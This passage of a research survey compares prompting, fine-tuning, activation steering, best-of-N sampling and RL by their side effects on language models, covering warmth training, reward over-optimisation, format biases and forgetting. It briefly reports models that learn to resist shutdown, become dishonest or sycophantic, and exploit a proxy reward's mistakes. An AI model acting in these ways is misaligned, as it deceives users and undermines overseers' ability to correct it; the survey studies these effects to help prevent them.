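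The behaviour in this case was compliance with harmful requests. Many of the top-ranked pairs were mislabelled, with the harmful answer marked as better. Swapping the labels of 30,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 78%, but accuracy on school mathematics fell from 72.5% to about 68%.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) applied the method to sycophancy, but removing 60,000 pairs did not make the model less sycophantic. The paper concludes that the cause is spread thinly across the data, although the ranking may also have missed the pairs that mattered. If the paper is right, filtering out a few bad examples will not solve the problem.

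### Predicting side effects before training

It would be better to know about a side effect before paying for the training run. Several methods try to predict it from a model's activations, and Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, count persona vectors, a 2025 technique for monitoring and controlling a model's character traits, among the tools for screening training data. A related method from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, works in three steps:

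1. Run the untrained model on each training example and record its activations at the last token.
2. Average these activations over all the examples.
3. Add the average, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the model's activations while it answers test questions, and count how often the unwanted behaviour appears.

This is activation steering with a direction taken from the training data. The average should contain traces of whatever the examples have in common, including patterns a reader wouldn't notice.

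Wang and colleagues tested it on datasets designed to make a model prefer something the examples never mention. People and language models had screened out any example visibly connected to the target. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target as its favourite animal, leader or place.

| Target | Before training | After training | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
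| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The third has the right direction but misses most of a very large change, and the fourth is wrong. New York fell to 0.8% even after training on ordinary data, so fine-tuning itself seems to have removed that preference, an effect the method didn't predict.

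Predictions about safety were less useful for choosing between datasets. Wang and colleagues compared two datasets of ordinary instructions with two datasets of code. The method predicted that training on either instruction dataset would lead to more unsafe answers than training on either code dataset, but both code datasets led to more unsafe answers than either instruction dataset.

Wang and colleagues tried values of the strength $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, but a developer making a real forecast wouldn't know which value was best. They also left mixtures of ordinary and biased examples for later work, though most real training sets would be mixtures. The method does save computing time, since the panda prediction took 449 seconds, compared with 2,519 for training.

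A simpler approach is to read the data and guess how it will change the model. Ye and colleagues tested this with datasets of about 150 examples, produced by searching for data that looks ordinary but has unexpected effects. One contains everyday questions and answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. They asked machine-learning researchers to read such datasets and choose a resulting behaviour from a list of eight. The 21 who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have been right in 50%, because many datasets caused more than one of the eight behaviours.

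GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials if any behaviour that the dataset caused counts as correct. If only the behaviour that the dataset was designed to cause counts, the model was right in 57% of trials and the researchers in 21%, with 12.5% expected by chance. When the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who always gave that answer would have done about as well as the researchers on the first measure.

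These datasets are harder than most because the search favoured data whose effects automated readers couldn't predict. Many of the effects were small, and some didn't recur when Ye and colleagues repeated the training. But the problem does occur in practice. They cite a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered this only after release and left that part of the training out of the next version.

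*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) examines predictions of broad misalignment from sets of 1,000 examples. It concludes that many such failures may be predictable, but forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to guide the choice of data. Like the other two studies, it tests only supervised fine-tuning. In RL, the model writes its own training examples as it learns, so there is no complete dataset to read beforehand.

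A developer can still examine the reward before RL begins by sampling many answers to each prompt from the base model, scoring them, and checking whether those with a given attribute receive higher rewards. This would show the direction in which light training is likely to push the attribute. OpenAI's goblin audit made the same comparison, but on outputs from a training run. The developer has to think of the attribute first, though, and there was no obvious reason to check for goblins.

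## Experiments that apply two methods to the same goal

Most of the experiments described so far tested one method at a time. Cho and colleagues found that the word "concise" in a prompt made replies seem less expert, and OpenAI counted mentions of goblins that a reward had encouraged, but these two effects have no common scale. To find out which method has smaller side effects, researchers have to apply both to the same model, aim for the same target and measure the same untargeted attributes.

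The methods should also be compared at equal success on the target. Suppose a prompt makes a chatbot's answers one point friendlier and adds two errors per hundred answers, while fine-tuning makes them three points friendlier and adds five errors. The prompt causes fewer errors in total but more per point of friendliness. Errors per point can also mislead, since the first point might add no errors and the third might add many. A better test would be to weaken the training until it adds only one point, then count the errors again. Chang and colleagues did not match the methods this way when they compared best-of-128 sampling with RL, and RL came much closer to the requested texts.

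Some researchers instead compare methods at equal KL divergence from the base model, although two methods can produce very different results at the same divergence.

### Warmth through training and through a prompt

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, used both fine-tuning and prompts to make models sound warmer. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and told GPT-4o to rewrite each reply as if it came from a close friend while keeping the meaning and all the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o.

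The researchers measured warmth by using GPT-2, a small older model, to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so they tested the models after two passes. Human raters also found the trained models warmer.

The untargeted attribute was accuracy. Averaged over the five models, error rates rose by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge (TriviaQA), 5.4 on conspiracy theories, 8.4 on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and 8.6 on medicine. In a regression that controlled for task and model, the average increase was 7.4 points. The increase was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

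*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, a preprint by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), gives a range of 10 to 30 points for the increase in errors in its abstract, which describes the worse cases rather than the typical one. The preprint reports that Qwen-32B's error rate rose by 27.5 points when a sad user stated a false belief, but GPT-4o's rose by only 6.9 points in the same situation. On questions without added context, Llama-8B lost only 0.25 points.

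Several checks suggest that warmth training did not simply damage the models. Scores on broad knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models gave shorter answers (734 characters compared with 877), but controlling for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The most informative check was to train three of the models on cold versions of the replies, which were direct and unemotional. The resulting changes in error rate ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The preprint describes the cold replies as the warm ones with the warmth removed. If so, any factual mistakes GPT-4o introduced while making the replies warmer are probably in both datasets, so they can't easily explain the difference in error rates between the warm and cold models.

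However, cold training in the control condition may have done less harm partly because it changed the model less. A model that already answers in a fairly neutral tone needs less change to sound cold than to sound like a close friend. Comparing the two kinds of training at equal distance from the original style, or at equal KL divergence, would test this.

Refusals also affect the results for some models. Ibrahim and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates on every task except conspiracy theories. Llama-70B refused 633 medical questions before warmth training and 50 afterward. If it tended to refuse questions it would have got wrong, some of its new errors were on questions that its earlier error rate left out. Qwen-32B's refusals on medical questions rose from 32 to 64, so a drop in refusals can't explain its results.

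### Did the prompt make the models equally warm?

Ibrahim and colleagues also gave Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o a system prompt with the same warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when rewriting the training data. They report that accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. The preprint gives detailed results for two of the models. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

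| User's message | Llama-70B, trained | Llama-70B, prompted | Qwen-32B, trained | Qwen-32B, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | −4.8 | +4.4 | −9.7 | −4.1 |
| With a false belief | −4.5 | +0.5 | −13.2 | −9.3 |
| With sadness | −11.5 | +2.1 | −20.8 | −5.1 |
| With sadness and a false belief | −10.2 | −3.7 | −27.5 | −10.3 |
| Average of all 18 conditions | −6.4 | +1.0 | −14.0 | −6.4 |

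The warm prompt made Llama-70B more accurate in 15 of the 18 conditions. The largest loss in the table was 3.7 points, although both versions of the paper mention losses of up to 12 points for this model. The 12-point figure may come from a single task, since the table averages over four.

Neither the preprint nor the *Nature* article gives a warmth score for the prompted models, so we don't know whether prompting made them as warm as training did. This could change the conclusion for Qwen-32B, where the drop in accuracy from prompting was 45% as large as the drop from training. If prompting also produced 45% as much extra warmth, the two methods reduced accuracy equally per unit of warmth gained. If it produced less than that, prompting reduced accuracy more per unit.

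The result for Llama-70B depends less on the missing score. Its average accuracy rose slightly with the prompt, so any warmth the prompt added did not lower accuracy on average. But training might not have lowered accuracy either if it had added only as much warmth as the prompt did. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of the open models after 0.5, 1 and 1.5 passes through the data, so they could measure the warmth of each prompted model and compare it with the saved copy of matching warmth.

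The instructions also differed on accuracy. GPT-4o had to preserve every fact when it rewrote the training replies, but the system prompt contained no such rule and only told the models to focus on changing their style. Adding "keep all facts accurate" to the system prompt might have reduced its side effects further, or it might have made the replies less warm, as negative prompts sometimes do.

The results for fine-tuning also depend on the training examples. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training. Ibrahim and colleagues had found nearly unchanged refusal rates on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, so the size of this side effect may depend on the attack or the data. To test whether warmth itself causes the harm,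 Cheung and Yang built examples in which disagreeable users receive warm but calming replies. Most friendly conversations give a model little practice at being kind to someone without going along with them.

### Emotion and personality

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, fine-tuning and changes to a model's internal signals on a wider range of targets. They steered four models toward particular emotions and personality traits, then tested the models' safety, truthfulness, fairness and ethics.

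Prompting reliably produced the requested emotion or trait but gave little control over its intensity. Vector injection, a form of activation steering, gave finer control but slightly reduced output quality. Finer control makes it easier to compare the two methods fairly, because a researcher can adjust the injection until it produces, for example, as much joy as a prompt does.

Some side effects were hard to predict from the target emotion. Steering models toward joy made them more likely to accept false information in adversarial tests, less careful about privacy and more biased in their preferences. Steering them toward anger made them more toxic but better at preventing information leaks. The joy result resembles that of the warmth study, where a pleasant manner also came with more factual errors. These findings don't establish which method causes the fewest side effects.

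Two methods can also produce different versions of the same trait. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues argue that prompts describing a personality tend to produce unrealistic behaviour, and offer 100,000 dialogues for training instead. If a prompted model acts out a caricature of an extravert and a trained one talks like a sociable person, comparing the two methods would be unfair even if both models scored the same on a personality test.

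### Reward at equal KL divergence

Comparisons of best-of-N sampling with RL usually measure success by reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models. A 6-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judges, and its score was the "gold" reward. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model for a proxy's score with each method and recorded the gold reward.

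In both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, as the model increasingly exploited the proxy's mistakes. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curves followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

The constants depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, for example, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$ nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N formula to results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

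RL needed much more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to reach the same gold reward, and more before the gold reward began to fall. At equal KL, best-of-N sampling had therefore gained more from optimising the proxy but was also closer to over-optimising it. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy reward, although RL started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak in gold reward.

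The choice of scale can decide which method looks better. Gao and colleagues conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without raising the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a lot.

Their RL runs used no KL penalty except in one set of experiments, where it had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping training earlier. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. They also didn't measure attributes such as length or tone, so the gap between proxy and gold reward shows that the proxy gave higher scores for something the gold model didn't, but doesn't identify what it was.

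A recent successor, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), compares best-of-N sampling with an idealised form of RL. The researchers generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, then either selected the best of N answers or reweighted the whole pool with the exponential formula from the opening section. Neither method required training the language model. As the proxy's training data grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward each method could reach grew in nearly the same way, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

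Under that formula alone, 500 times as much data would raise the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula fitted the smallest proxy's results for both methods with an $R^2$ of 0.99. The similarity between the methods suggests that much of the difference Gao and colleagues found comes from the process of training a model rather than from the goal that RL pursues. But the two studies use different models and data, so testing this idea would require adding a trained model to the newer experiment.

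### Divergence that adds no reward

A short calculation shows how training could use extra divergence. Every output $y$ has a reward $r$, so we can split the KL divergence into a part that changes how often each reward occurs and a part that changes which outputs occur at each reward:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(r) \,\|\, \pi_0(r)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{r \sim \pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid r) \,\|\, \pi_0(y \mid r)\big)\Big]$$

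The average reward depends only on how often each reward occurs. Best-of-N sampling treats outputs with equal rewards alike, so the second part is zero. Training can also make a model more likely to produce one of two equally good outputs than the other, perhaps because that output begins with a phrase that was common in training. This increases the second part without raising the reward.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove that best-of-N sampling comes close to the highest possible win rate against the base model, as judged by the reward, at a given KL divergence. The best method multiplies each output's probability by $e^{cu}$, where $u$ is the percentile of its reward (from 0 to 1) and $c$ sets the strength. Best-of-2 sampling wins 66.7% of comparisons, while the best method with the same divergence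 wins about 67.6%. The difference is smaller for larger $N$.

Gui and colleagues say that best-of-N sampling minimally affects "off-target" attributes. The theorem shows this only if KL divergence is a good measure of such changes. The theorem doesn't account for changes that occur because an attribute is correlated with the reward. Suppose length and reward have a correlation of 0.72 among the answers to each prompt, the same value Singhal and colleagues report for one of their reward models. If both are normally distributed, best-of-8 sampling raises the reward by 1.42 standard deviations and length by $0.72 \times 1.42 \approx 1.0$ standard deviation. The optimal method would lengthen answers by a similar amount.

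### Length at equal win rates

Gui and colleagues also directly measured an untargeted attribute, answer length. They plotted each model's average answer length against its win rate on a dataset of single-turn conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. This is close to a matched comparison, because a reader can look for methods with similar win rates and compare how much each changed the length.

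Best-of-8 sampling reached a high win rate with little change in length. The other trained models needed larger changes in length to reach the same win rate. They included models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect large differences in length, so a comparison at equal KL could have missed this side effect.

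BoNBoN, the paper's own training method, teaches a model to imitate best-of-N sampling so that it needs only one draw per answer. For each prompt, the base model writes $n$ answers, and the training uses the best and the worst. Imitating only the best ones brought little improvement, so BoNBoN also trains the model to favour the best answer over the worst by a specific amount. Best-of-$n$ sampling increases the logarithm of the odds between these two answers by an average of

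$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

which is about 18.2 for $n = 8$. Training aims for this value instead of widening the gap indefinitely. The resulting model won far more often than other trained models that had changed length equally little.

The result suggests that training doesn't have to cause larger side effects than selection if the model is trained on its own outputs and training has a definite stopping point. But the plot covers only length, and two 100-word answers can differ completely in tone. The experiment also used only one dataset.

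Correcting for length during preference training has worked less well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the relation between KL divergence and win rate but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point by a tighter KL limit, also relied more on simple features such as length. A tighter limit could therefore reduce the total change in a model's answers while making length a larger share of that change.

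### Lists, bold text and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) shows that both best-of-N sampling and online iterative DPO can exploit format biases in a reward model, because adding a list is easier than improving an answer. Human evaluators, GPT-4 and several highly ranked reward models favoured answers with lists, links, bold text or emojis. Biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to give a reward model a significant format bias.

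In online iterative DPO, the model writes new answers in each round, a preference model picks the better ones, and training continues on the result. This can amplify a format bias more than a single round of selection does. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain emojis and the reward always favours them. Best-of-8 sampling then returns an answer with emojis 57% of the time. If the model learned to use emojis in exactly 57% of its answers, a second round of best-of-8 sampling would raise the share above 99%. Best-of-N sampling alone doesn't change the model, which would still write emojis in 10% of its answers.

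### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning methods can also differ from each other in their side effects. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) addresses why models forget less when trained with online RL, in which a model learns from its own current outputs. Forgetting here means losing skills the model had before training, such as solving an unrelated kind of problem. This side effect concerns skills rather than style, so a model could keep all its skills and still become more formal.

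One possible reason is that fine-tuning on demonstrations can also change which correct method the model uses, which adds to the KL divergence. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly in 25% of attempts, 20% with method A and 5% with method B. Ideal RL that rewards only correct answers makes every answer correct and keeps the ratio of A to B at four to one, for a divergence of $\log(1/0.25) \approx 1.4$. Fine-tuning the model to imitate a textbook that uses only method B also makes every answer correct, but the divergence is $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$. The extra 1.6 comes entirely from replacing correct uses of method A with method B.

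The two models are equally successful on the target, so comparing them would be fair. The example also shows that the source of the training data matters more than the name of the method. If the developer had used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, a model that imitated them perfectly would also have kept the four-to-one ratio. The warmth study used replies rewritten by another model, which resembles the textbook case. The study did not test whether RL with a reward for warmth would have reduced accuracy less.

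### The comparisons side by side

The table lists the main comparisons and whether each one matched the methods on the target.

| Study | Methods | Target | Untargeted attributes | Target success matched? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Best-of-128, RL | Difficulty or formality | The other of the two | No | RL came closer to the request, but its share of unrequested change was no smaller |
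| Ibrahim and colleagues | Prompt, supervised fine-tuning | Warmth | Accuracy, agreement with false beliefs | No warmth scores for prompts | Smaller and less consistent losses with prompts |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Prompt, fine-tuning, vector injection | Emotion, personality | Safety, truthfulness, fairness, ethics | Harder with prompts, which give little control over intensity | Side effects varied by emotion |
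| Gao and colleagues | Best-of-N, RL | Gold reward | None measured separately | Compared at equal KL and at equal proxy reward | RL used far more KL, but the methods looked similar at equal proxy reward |
| Aouad and colleagues | Best-of-N, idealised RL | Gold reward | None measured separately | Each method at its best strength | Nearly the same growth with more preference data |
| Gui and colleagues | Best-of-8, BoNBoN, other preference training | Win rate | Length | Approximately, by plotting length against win rate | Best-of-8 and BoNBoN changed length least for a high win rate |
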